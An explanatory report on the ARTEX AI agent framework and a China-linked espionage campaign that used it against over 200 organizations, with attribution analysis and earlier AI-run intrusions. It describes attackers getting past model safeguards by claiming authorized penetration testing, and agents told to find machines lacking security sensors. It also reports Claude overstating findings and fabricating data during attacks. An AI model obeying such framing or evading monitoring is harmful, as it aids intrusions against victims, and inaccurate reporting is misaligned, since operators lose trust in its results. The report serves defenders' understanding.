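# The Vapor Panda campaign of October 2026: AI agents used against more than 200 organizations

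## What CrowdStrike reported, and the terms needed to follow it

On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). It reported that a China-linked espionage group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, had used an AI hacking tool named ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The activity began on 17 October, and the count covers 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation activity at nine of the organizations, meaning that the intruders did something further after breaking in, such as installing malware or exploring the network. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) and Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) repeated the figures a day later.

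The targets included foreign ministries, American semiconductor and defense companies, and telephone carriers. An organization counts as targeted if the attackers scanned it or tried to break in, even if they failed. CrowdStrike also told Kapko that the attackers had broken into about 70% of the targets, or about 140 organizations, but that figure includes break-ins about which CrowdStrike was only moderately confident.

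### From July to December 2026

ARTEX had been public for about three months when CrowdStrike published its report, and attackers had been using it for at least two months. The dates for ARTEX come from an FBI alert to companies, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

- July: A developer using the name Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
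- August: Attackers are using ARTEX by this month at the latest.
- September: A China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 is using it against hundreds of organizations, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026).
- 7 October: CrowdStrike describes a data theft from South Korean financial institutions in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).
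- 8 October: The developer withdraws the code from GitHub after reports of abuse.
- 17 October: Vapor Panda's campaign begins.
- 21 October: Microsoft blames Storm-0940 for an attack through the software company ConnectWise, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026).
- 29 October: CrowdStrike reports the Vapor Panda campaign.
- 13 November: The FBI issues its alert on ARTEX.
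- Week of 30 November: CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, publishes guidance on tools of this kind, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes.
- 5 December: The FBI extends its warning to AI attack tools in general, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026).

Not every source agrees on the first date: Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, puts the release in August. The November alert also came out during a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation regulator, and some readers will have met the name ARTEX in that connection. As of 17 November officials had linked none of the outages to it, as Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?*

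The ConnectWise attack shows how easily attempted access can be reported as successful access. In one version of its alert, the FBI wrote that the attack gave access to more than 2,250 "tenants", the separate areas that Microsoft's cloud customers rent. The version reprinted in *FBI warning* (Hays Post, 2026) refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" at the same number of tenants. Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026).

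Both FBI documents also use "super intelligence", or SI, where nearly everyone else writes AI. On 29 September President Trump signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that tells federal agencies to replace "AI" with the new term. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?* AI developers typically use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but the FBI is using it to mean AI and is not claiming that hackers have such an intellect.

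### How an intrusion proceeds

An accounting firm with forty staff might have a public website, a mail server that people can reach from home, a laptop for each employee, a file server with clients' tax records, and a directory server that holds everyone's accounts and controls what each person can open. It might also have an old client portal that a former employee set up and nobody has updated since.

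An intruder starts with reconnaissance, which means listing everything the firm exposes to the internet and collecting staff names. This can reveal systems like the forgotten portal. According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding and exploiting such neglected systems, including supplier portals, legacy services and mobile app backends.

The intruder then tries to gain first access. The portal may have a known software flaw. If it doesn't, the intruder can try password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords against many accounts. Thousands of guesses at one account would lock it, but two or three guesses at each of forty accounts may go unnoticed, and the intruder gets in if just one accountant uses a common password. In a report on attacks against technology companies, CrowdStrike (2026) described a spraying campaign by another Chinese group, Murky Panda, that affected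 more than 340 entities in the United States.

Once inside, the intruder wants a way to return in case the firm patches the portal or changes the password. Malware that provides one is called a backdoor. A web shell, which serves a similar purpose, is a small file planted on a web server that lets an outsider run commands by sending what look like ordinary web requests. The Hacker News reported that in the Vapor Panda campaign the attackers installed a backdoor known as BLOODALCHEMY and the operator had the agents write web shells.

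The portal server itself holds little worth stealing, so the intruder next works out which other machines the server can reach, which accounts exist and what security monitoring is in place. In a large organization, this means reading a lot of data. The FBI mentions a case in which ARTEX's users catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory. In particular, the intruder looks for endpoint sensors, which are security programs that run on individual computers, record suspicious activity and can block it. Activity on a machine without one is much less likely to be noticed.

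At this point the intruder has only the rights of the portal or of one accountant. Gaining an administrator's rights, called privilege escalation, often takes no great skill. An administrator's password may be in a script, or a key that should have been replaced years ago may still work. Better rights allow lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside the same network, such as from the portal to a laptop and then to the file server. A sensor can still stop the intruder at this stage. The FBI lists attempts to reach the victims' directory servers that endpoint protection blocked.

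In the last step, called exfiltration, the intruder steals the tax records by copying them to a machine outside the firm. An espionage group may then stay in the network for months and keep reading the firm's email.

In a real intrusion, attackers repeat steps, because they have to explore each new machine they reach and may need to search for passwords again. This repetition is slow for a person but well suited to automation. According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

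### Why testers and attackers use the same tool

Companies hire specialists to do nearly all of this to their own systems, in what is called a penetration test. A contract sets which machines the testers may touch and when, and the testers report the weaknesses they find. If they skipped the scouting or the lateral movement, the company would not learn what a real intruder could reach, so they follow the same steps as intruders and want the same software.

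The owner's permission separates penetration testing from an attack, and a program can't reliably check for it. According to the FBI, ARTEX's developer said the tool was for authorized testing within defined scopes. Attackers can claim to be testers, and the FBI's December notice lists web traffic containing friendly keywords such as "authorized" among the signs of an attack. The same claim can work on AI models. The FBI assesses that DeepSeek's cheaper models appeal to ARTEX users partly because they show no observable guardrails when a request is framed as penetration testing.

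ThreatRoundup points out that some of the ARTEX control panels researchers have found on the open internet belong to other researchers and to "red teams", testers who play the attacker. A running copy of ARTEX is therefore not in itself evidence of a crime.

### Language models, agents and tokens

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese service DeepSeek are built on such models. On its own, a model can describe a break-in but cannot connect to a network. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. An agent directed at the accounting firm's portal might request the login page, read the error message, conclude that the software is out of date and use that to choose its next step.

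ARTEX directs outside models and has none of its own. It divides the work between agents that plan and agents that carry out the plan. Vapor Panda ran it mainly with DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator set the goals and intervened along the way. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes the arrangement as one human directing a hierarchy of agents, which is more accurate than the "autonomous" AI hacker described in some headlines.

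Companies that sell access to language models bill by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. Agents use up tokens quickly because the model rereads the accumulated record of the job at almost every step. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to CrowdStrike's analysis as quoted by The Hacker News. At the usual rate of roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about a billion words, though much of it would have been the same material reread. The total indicates how much processing the agents did but is little evidence of how well they did the work.

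### What the names of hacking groups mean

Hacking groups have no official names. When a security company finds that several break-ins share malware, servers or habits, it groups them and gives the cluster a name. CrowdStrike's names end in a creature that stands for a country, such as Panda for groups it ties to China and Chollima, a winged horse of Korean legend, for North Korean ones. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in its annual threat hunting report that it was tracking more than 290 named adversaries by August 2026. Microsoft uses weather terms, with Typhoon for Chinese groups and Sleet for North Korean ones. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) includes examples of both. "Storm" with a number marks a group that Microsoft regards as still developing and may name later.

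One group can have several names because each company sees mostly its own customers' machines and includes in the cluster only the activity it has evidence for. CrowdStrike used to call Vapor Panda "VexatiousTemper". The Hacker News notes that the group also overlaps with one that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. This means that the two companies are tracking some of the same activity, but the people behind the two groups may or may not be exactly the same.

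CrowdStrike has said that the Vapor Panda campaign is separate from the activity Microsoft described under the name Storm-0940. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 are easy to confuse because both have been active since 2021, favor password spraying and were using ARTEX in October 2026. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft knows of no other company's name for Storm-0940.

"China-linked" means that the evidence ties a group to China and, when the subject is espionage, that its work appears to serve the Chinese state. The term does not specify who pays the operators or whether any official ordered a particular break-in. A weaker term is "Chinese-speaking", which Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used for another attacker who used DeepSeek as an autonomous agent. It identifies only a language, and the speaker could live anywhere. A stronger claim would name a ministry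 or a military unit, or take the form of criminal charges against individuals. News reports tend to use stronger terms than "China-linked", and both The Hacker News and Kapko call Vapor Panda state-sponsored or state-backed. CrowdStrike's own terms include "China-nexus". Its head of counter-adversary operations, Adam Meyers, told Kapko that the group concentrates on sectors and places that Beijing considers important. That focus suggests state involvement because Beijing would benefit, but it does not establish who gave the orders.

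China's government routinely rejects accusations of this kind. In a separate case in August 2026, American authorities seized internet domains that they linked to Chinese state hackers. Beijing then warned Washington against "smearing" it (CNA, *China rejects US hacking claims*, 2026), and the Foreign Ministry's spokesman said that the American statement "lacks evidence" (Feng, *China rejects US cyber smear*, 2026).

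### A single commercial source

Nearly everything public about the Vapor Panda campaign comes from CrowdStrike. Trent's essay and KIberblick's German-language *ARTEX* (2026) give the same three figures, and The Hacker News gives all but the number of countries. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because all three summarize the same report. Kapko added new information by interviewing Meyers, but Meyers is also from CrowdStrike.

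CrowdStrike sells an endpoint sensor called Falcon, and it reported that Vapor Panda's operators told their agents to look for Windows machines that did not have Falcon installed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports both facts together. The detail is believable, since any competent intruder would rather avoid a sensor, but it is also very good advertising for CrowdStrike. The FBI lists the same behavior in its November alert on ARTEX techniques. But the FBI drew on published company research for that alert and may be repeating CrowdStrike, so I would not count it as independent confirmation.

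CrowdStrike says it worked from transcripts, the recorded exchanges between the operator, the agents and their tools, which it recovered from the attackers' own server. Transcripts are much better evidence than a guess from similar malware, but outsiders have nothing to check them against. As of 3 November, neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's news story about it cited confirmation from a victim or a government, according to Bot Mutiny, and most of the compromised organizations remained unnamed. This lack of confirmation is not a reason to think the report is false.

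The FBI's later documents do little to fill the gap. The summary of its November alert lists two notable campaigns, the South Korean thefts and the ConnectWise attack, but not Vapor Panda's. Its December notice names no victims, as ThreatRoundup observes. CrowdStrike had listed an unnamed Greek government body among the targets, and after its report came out, news broke of an attack on Greece's foreign and justice ministries. iGuRu.gr's *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (2026) asked on 1 December whether this was the same campaign, and admitted that it was tempting to connect the two.

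## Who Vapor Panda is, and how the campaign was attributed to it

CrowdStrike first identified the group in February 2021, when it was breaking into Microsoft Exchange mail servers. According to *Vapor Panda*, CrowdStrike's public profile of the group, the intruders used ProxyLogon, a chain of four software flaws that let an outsider take over an Exchange server without a password. Microsoft released its fix on 2 March, so the group had a working attack before anyone could patch against it. The security company ESET soon counted at least ten hacking groups using the same flaws, including several that had also started before the fix.

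CrowdStrike first tracked the break-ins under the name VexatiousTemper, before it had attributed them to a named adversary. Its profile of Vapor Panda now describes a China-based group that aims to gather intelligence and steal intellectual property. Bot Mutiny, citing CrowdStrike's October findings, reports that since 2021 the group has mainly targeted governments, think tanks, energy companies and extractive industries such as oil.

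CrowdStrike, quoted by The Hacker News, calls the group's mission "access development", which means breaking into networks and keeping a way back in, even when there is nothing urgent to steal. A foothold in a foreign ministry's mail server, for example, may become much more useful once a trade negotiation starts. Such a group wants many footholds, and ARTEX lets a small team try for more of them. CrowdStrike therefore sees the October campaign as an expansion of the old mission, and KIberblick likewise describes ARTEX as a way to gain more access in less time.

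Some of the October targets were unusual for Vapor Panda. Foreign ministries and think tanks fit its history, but chip makers, drug companies and telephone carriers are outside what CrowdStrike calls the group's main sectors. CrowdStrike had also never seen the group use AI-driven tools. An analyst would not have identified Vapor Panda from the tools or the full range of targets, so the attribution needs other evidence.

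### What Trend Micro documented as Earth Estries

CrowdStrike's profile of Vapor Panda lists "Earth Estries" as the name others in the industry use for the group. Trend Micro introduced that name in August 2023, in a report on espionage against government bodies and technology companies in the Philippines, Taiwan, Malaysia, South Africa, Germany and the United States. Trend Micro dated the group's activity to at least 2020. The intruders took over administrators' accounts and spread through the internal network. They removed their backdoor after each round of work and installed a new one when they returned, which left investigators less to find.

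In a longer report in November 2024, Trend Micro counted more than 20 compromised organizations, including telecommunications companies, government agencies, chemical and transport firms, and charities. The group had broken in by several methods, including ProxyLogon. Trend Micro also described a new backdoor, GHOSTSPIDER, which the group had used against telecommunications companies in Southeast Asia. It suspected that different people handled different regions and industries, and that separate teams ran the servers behind the various backdoors. If so, even "Earth Estries" may be a name for several teams with a common supplier or employer.

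In October 2025 Trend Micro reported that Earth Estries appeared to be passing access to compromised networks to another Chinese group, Earth Naga. This fits CrowdStrike's idea of an access-development mission, because a group can hand over access. Sharing access also makes attribution harder. When one group breaks in and another later moves around the network, an investigator may find both groups' malware on the same machine and credit the whole intrusion to one of them.

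It is unclear how much of this activity also belongs to Vapor Panda. The overlap could be a few shared servers or nearly everything Trend Micro and CrowdStrike have recorded. Both groups spy on governments and both used ProxyLogon, but telecommunications companies are prominent in Trend Micro's account, while CrowdStrike emphasizes think tanks, energy and extraction. This difference may only reflect which customers each security company has. Until one of them publishes a detailed comparison, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole history of Earth Estries to Vapor Panda.

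### Is Vapor Panda the same as Salt Typhoon?

The question matters because Salt Typhoon is one of the best-known hacking groups in the world. US agencies believe it broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies in 2024 (Greig, *Microsoft*, 2026). The breaches allegedly exposed communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

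Identifying Vapor Panda as Salt Typhoon requires assuming that Vapor Panda is Earth Estries and that Earth Estries is Salt Typhoon. News outlets often make the second assumption. BleepingComputer, for example, has routinely given Earth Estries as another name for Salt Typhoon. But Trend Micro said in a November 2024 report that it did not have enough evidence to connect Earth Estries with the Salt Typhoon attacks then in the news. It confirmed only that some of Earth Estries's methods overlapped with those of FamousSparrow and GhostEmperor.

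Microsoft counts both FamousSparrow and GhostEmperor as Salt Typhoon, which is probably why the names were conflated. But ESET, which discovered FamousSparrow, disagreed in March 2025. It pointed out that Microsoft had published no technical details to support the grouping, and continued to treat FamousSparrow as a separate group with loose links to the others.

CrowdStrike's naming is the strongest reason to keep Vapor Panda and Salt Typhoon apart. It attributed the October campaign to Vapor Panda, but it calls the group behind the telecommunications breaches Operator Panda. In August 2025, American and allied agencies listed Operator Panda, Salt Typhoon and GhostEmperor among the industry's names for partly overlapping activity. CrowdStrike could be wrong about where one group ends and the other begins, and the two could share staff or suppliers. But reporting its findings as a Salt Typhoon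 campaign adds a claim that CrowdStrike did not make.

The confusion became more likely on 25 November 2026, when Microsoft named Salt Typhoon among the groups using ARTEX. The summary of Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) does not mention Vapor Panda, and Greig's article on the statement mentions neither Vapor Panda nor the October campaign. As of early December, nobody appears to have publicly tied Microsoft's statement to that campaign. The shared use of ARTEX is no reason to connect them, because by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, according to the FBI, and the total number in use was probably much higher.

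### BLOODALCHEMY and its family

BLOODALCHEMY, the backdoor that the attackers installed at the nine confirmed victims, is better evidence of who they were than ARTEX, because anyone could download ARTEX and BLOODALCHEMY has circulated much less widely.

Elastic Security Labs, the research arm of the software company Elastic, published the first analysis of the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor in October 2023. It had found the backdoor among a set of tools, which it labeled REF5961, used to spy on governments in Southeast Asia. BLOODALCHEMY could send its operators information about the infected machine, run programs, replace its own files and remove itself. Elastic thought these abilities were rather limited and guessed that the malware was unfinished, part of a larger toolkit, or built for one narrow job.

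The attackers use legitimate software to load the backdoor. They place a harmless program next to a malicious file named after a component the program expects. When the program starts, it loads the malicious file, and security software detects only a trusted program running. Elastic's sample used a utility from the printer maker Brother. According to Trent, the attackers in October 2026 used a program called GameHook, renamed to look like a standard part of Windows. This similarity is weak evidence of who was responsible, since many Chinese groups and plenty of others use the same technique.

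In May 2024 the Japanese company ITOCHU Cyber & Intelligence concluded from code comparisons that the BLOODALCHEMY malware was a developed version of an earlier backdoor, Deed RAT, which in turn descended from ShadowPad. Kaspersky had discovered ShadowPad in 2017, hidden inside a commercial server-management product. It later spread among Chinese espionage groups, and in 2021 the security company SentinelOne concluded that ShadowPad's makers were selling it privately to a limited set of customers.

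This ancestry points toward China, but not to a single group. CrowdStrike's *Vault Panda*, a profile of another Chinese adversary, lists ShadowPad among the "shared China-nexus malware families" available to that group. The Russian company Positive Technologies documented a group called Space Pirates using Deed RAT. Trend Micro, which calls the malware SNAPPYBEE, found Earth Estries using it and said that Chinese groups share it. Earth Estries overlaps with Vapor Panda, and Deed RAT is a close relative of BLOODALCHEMY, so this finding modestly supports CrowdStrike's attribution.

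Fewer users of BLOODALCHEMY itself are publicly known. The malware appeared in the REF5961 activity and in the intrusion that ITOCHU investigated but did not attribute to a named group. For background on the malware, The Hacker News also refers readers to its August 2026 article on SilkParasite, an espionage campaign, so BLOODALCHEMY was apparently in use elsewhere only two months before Vapor Panda's campaign. REF5961 is a label for a set of tools and break-ins, and its operators could be Vapor Panda, a related team or some other customer of the same developer.

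*Surfacing A Hydra*, a set of slides by Demboski (2024), shows how hard attribution can be. It covers the security company Sophos's investigation of Chinese espionage against a government organization in Southeast Asia. The investigators found overlaps with six known groups or sets of activity, including REF5961, and described the initial attribution as "puzzling". Demboski said this was partly because Chinese groups share tools and reuse servers, and partly because the security industry is quick to announce a new group when it may only have found a new campaign.

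### How far the evidence goes

The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered are the best evidence on whether the campaign came from China. The operator wrote to the agents in Chinese, and the timestamps were in China Standard Time. In the instruction to look for machines without Falcon, the operator called the sensor "猎鹰", the Chinese word for the bird. Trent identifies the term as Chinese hackers' slang.

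An outsider could fake any of this evidence. Timestamps depend on how someone has set a clock, and Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines keep the same time as China. The operator wrote the messages, but the Chinese label "human instruction" above them may have come from ARTEX, which has a Chinese developer. However, an outsider would have a reason to plant false clues in the transcripts only if they expected someone to read them. CrowdStrike obtained the transcripts because the attackers' server intermittently exposed them, which looks much more like carelessness than staging. The slang also suggests someone used to discussing this work in Chinese. Together, the transcripts and the malware make it very likely that the operator speaks Chinese and likely that the operator is in China.

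Investigators might learn more from the timestamps if CrowdStrike published them in full. They often chart the hours when intruders are active, as the Sophos team did, to see whether the intruders keep office hours and in which time zone. Agents can work all night, so their traffic would be a poor guide to when people were working, but the timestamps of the human instructions would still show when a person was at the keyboard.

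The choice of DeepSeek adds almost nothing to the evidence for the attribution. According to the FBI, Chinese models are the most common on attackers' ARTEX servers in general, and a criminal in any country could choose DeepSeek because it is cheap and lacks guardrails.

The link to Vapor Panda specifically is the weakest part of the public case. Bot Mutiny's summary reports that CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to Vapor Panda but gives no reason for choosing it over other Chinese groups. The use of BLOODALCHEMY narrows the candidates to groups with access to that malware. The targeting of ministries and think tanks fits Vapor Panda's history, but it would also fit many other espionage groups.

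CrowdStrike's earlier work suggests that it had more evidence. Three weeks before, in its report on the South Korean thefts, CrowdStrike had called the attacker an "unknown threat actor". That attacker also used ARTEX and, according to BleepingComputer's reporting as summarized by Bot Mutiny, spoke Chinese. CrowdStrike evidently did not think that a Chinese speaker with ARTEX was enough to name a group. In the Vapor Panda case, it may have recognized servers, a particular build of the malware or habits from intrusions it had investigated since 2021. Security companies often withhold such details, partly so that attackers don't learn what to change. It is reasonable to trust CrowdStrike somewhat because of its record, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

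The malware is also direct evidence for only a small part of the campaign, since CrowdStrike reported BLOODALCHEMY at nine of the more than 200 organizations. The others are linked to those nine because the attacks all came from the same controller, a single ARTEX server. This is a good link if only one group used the server. But Chinese groups share much else, and if two teams shared the server, a group other than Vapor Panda could have attacked some of the targets.

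The targets are the main evidence of a link to the Chinese state. They included a European country's presidency, prime minister's office and intelligence services, where the obvious thing to steal is political information. The drug and chip companies could interest either a government or a commercial rival. The malware and the language don't help show a state link, because a contractor or a freelancer selling access might use the same backdoor and write the same Chinese. CrowdStrike's profile of Vapor Panda lists its motivation as "State-Sponsored", but that describes the group as a whole and doesn't identify a sponsor for the October break-ins.

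Governments sometimes go further and name a company involved in a campaign. FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) named a company, Integrity Technology Group, as having enabled the attackers in a different campaign. Ten agencies from seven countries issued that advisory on 8 October 2026. Once a company is named, investigators can examine it and governments can sanction it. Nobody has publicly named a company, a ministry or a person behind Vapor Panda's campaign.

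Greece might eventually provide independent evidence of who was responsible. When the attack on its ministries became news on 30 November, the first reports mentioned "Chinese traces", according to iGuRu.gr. But Greek media also say that CrowdStrike found the exposed files and alerted the authorities. So even if the breach turns out to be part of the October campaign, it will count as independent evidence only if Greek investigators publish their own findings.

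## AI agents in real intrusions before ARTEX, 2025 to summer 2026

Bot Mutiny quotes CrowdStrike as calling the October campaign "an escalation in China-nexus use of AI agents". According to CrowdStrike, Chinese groups had previously used agents for one intrusion at a time, but now a single operator was directing several at once. Even limited to Chinese groups, this claim is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had reported a year earlier about a group it calls GTG-1002.

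### GTG-1002, September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and disclosed it in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

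Criminals had already used Claude Code to break into networks. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who used it against at least 17 organizations, but that person closely directed the work. GTG-1002's operators built a framework that needed much less of their attention. An operator entered a target, and the framework broke the job into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. They used mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools and built their own software to connect Claude to them.

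The framework worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record of each, so an attack could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. The operators stepped in to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an attack for it and explore the systems behind it, while the operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes.

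Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work", based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. It is unclear what the percentage measures. If it measures time, the operator's share was about 1% to 14% in the two examples, compared with Anthropic's estimate of 10% to 20% for the whole campaign. It is also unclear whether either range includes the time spent building the framework. Five minutes spent by an operator deciding whether an attack goes ahead may also affect the outcome more than three hours of scanning by an agent.

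Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic saw as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers doubted the report. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are server addresses, file traces and similar details that let other defenders search for the same intruder. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about this, and pointed out that existing security products could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques in the report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. He asked why a model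 would obey hackers 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery and refusals. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also had to correct the claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

These objections mainly concern how skilled the operation was and how little help the AI needed. Anthropic is in a good position to know how many organizations the group targeted and whether the attacks ran in parallel, because the requests passed through its service. The attribution to the Chinese state is harder to take on trust, because the report presents no evidence for it.

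### More attackers, December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The cases show what some attackers could already do with AI, but they are a poor guide to what attackers ordinarily do, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones.

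The closest precedent for Vapor Panda's campaign is a Chinese-speaking espionage team that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its members probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and two of them were computing undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organizations, including government agencies in several countries. A lead agent divided the scouting and the work inside victims' networks among many parallel subagents. The team saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Some of the work, including the search for new software flaws, continued while the team was away. The known victims included an education-technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency, from which the team took citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses.

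Another Chinese-speaking attacker, known as knaithe, used DeepSeek with an agent framework called Hermes Agent against more than 460 servers, according to ThreatCluster, a site that groups security news. This is apparently the attacker Unit 42 described. The figure can't be compared directly with counts of targeted organizations, because one organization can own hundreds of servers.

A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its passwords and keys. It then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adjusting the attack slightly for each one. Anthropic also describes an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, that broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies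 in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. As the breach of the software provider shows, a single break-in can affect many organizations, so a long list of victims is weak evidence that agents broke into many networks.

On 21 October 2026, eight days before its Vapor Panda report, CrowdStrike described four groups that had used AI agents in attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's reporting, the groups used Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August, often getting past the models' safeguards by presenting the work as authorized testing. The last weeks of that period overlap with ARTEX's release. According to Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, two of the four groups had sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects an agent's model to its tools. The other two had simple harnesses and still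 broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers' budget for tokens is the main limit on such a campaign, and that engineering is less of a barrier. It expected low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the following year.

If attackers are limited by tokens, they have a good reason to steal them. In Anthropic's cases, ShinyHunters affiliates switched to running their attacks through a victim's AI account once they found its keys, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely on stolen keys. The victims paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under their names. In May 2026, CrowdStrike recorded someone using a stolen cloud account to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, apparently to resell the access.

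The phrase "from single intrusions" poorly describes what Chinese attackers in general were doing before October 2026, though it may fit the cases CrowdStrike had investigated itself. The argument for an escalation in pace is stronger. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days, or about 18 a day, compared with seven or eight a day in GTG-50020's run against AI companies. But each AI company may have taken more effort to attack, and Vapor Panda's count includes organizations that the attackers only scanned.

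### What CrowdStrike's annual figures showed

While these cases were accumulating, the total number of intrusions that CrowdStrike recorded barely rose, according to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers the year to 30 June 2026. Attackers who used AI mostly used it to write malicious code and commands, especially routine commands to run after they had got in. This let less skilled attackers produce more reliable scripts, but it gave AI a much smaller role than having an agent carry out a whole intrusion.

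The number of intrusions CrowdStrike recorded rose by about 4%, after a 27% rise the year before. CrowdStrike had also started counting automated attacks as well as those in which a person types the commands, which should have raised the number. It attributes the slower growth to attackers putting more time into complex campaigns and relying less on crude bulk attacks. That may be right, but agents had evidently not caused a large increase in break-ins among CrowdStrike's customers by the end of June.

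By contrast, an August Bloomberg story reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving mundane tasks to AI and using it to develop malware (*China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Both findings could be true, since a few groups can double their attacks without much effect on the total. A before-and-after comparison also can't establish that AI caused the increase. The situation may also have changed quickly after June. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that by early September CrowdStrike had tracked 26 agent-run intrusions in 30 days.

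CrowdStrike wrote in its annual report that AI agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate people did, but in its press release it said that leads triggered by agents *grew* 2.5 times as fast. Neither figure is a measure of attacks, because a lead is activity that may deserve a closer look, and a company's own coding agents can presumably trigger one. CrowdStrike handles about 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

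The speed of attacks is not good evidence of AI use either. In the first half of 2026, attackers often exploited a newly disclosed flaw within two days of someone publishing code that demonstrated it. CrowdStrike notes that this pattern began before advanced AI was widely used in vulnerability research.

### Tests under controlled conditions

Reports on real attacks depend on what investigators happen to recover, whereas researchers running an experiment know how many times an agent tried and can check whether it succeeded.

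*On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on ten test networks of 25 to 50 machines. An agent had to find a way in, move between machines and steal data. Leading language models that wrote their own low-level commands did not fully succeed in any of the networks. They often chose irrelevant actions or got the commands for sensible ones wrong. The researchers then added Incalmo, software that translated a model's general orders, such as "scan this network", into working commands and kept track of what the agent had found and which attack paths were open. With Incalmo, models carried out multistage attacks in nine of the ten networks, and even smaller models fully succeeded in five. At least in early 2025, good supporting software could make more difference than a larger model, which helps explain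 why a free framework like ARTEX would appeal to attackers.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professional testers and several AI systems look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system (not to be confused with ARTEX), could investigate several leads at once by starting a subagent for each. It submitted eleven findings, nine of them valid, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

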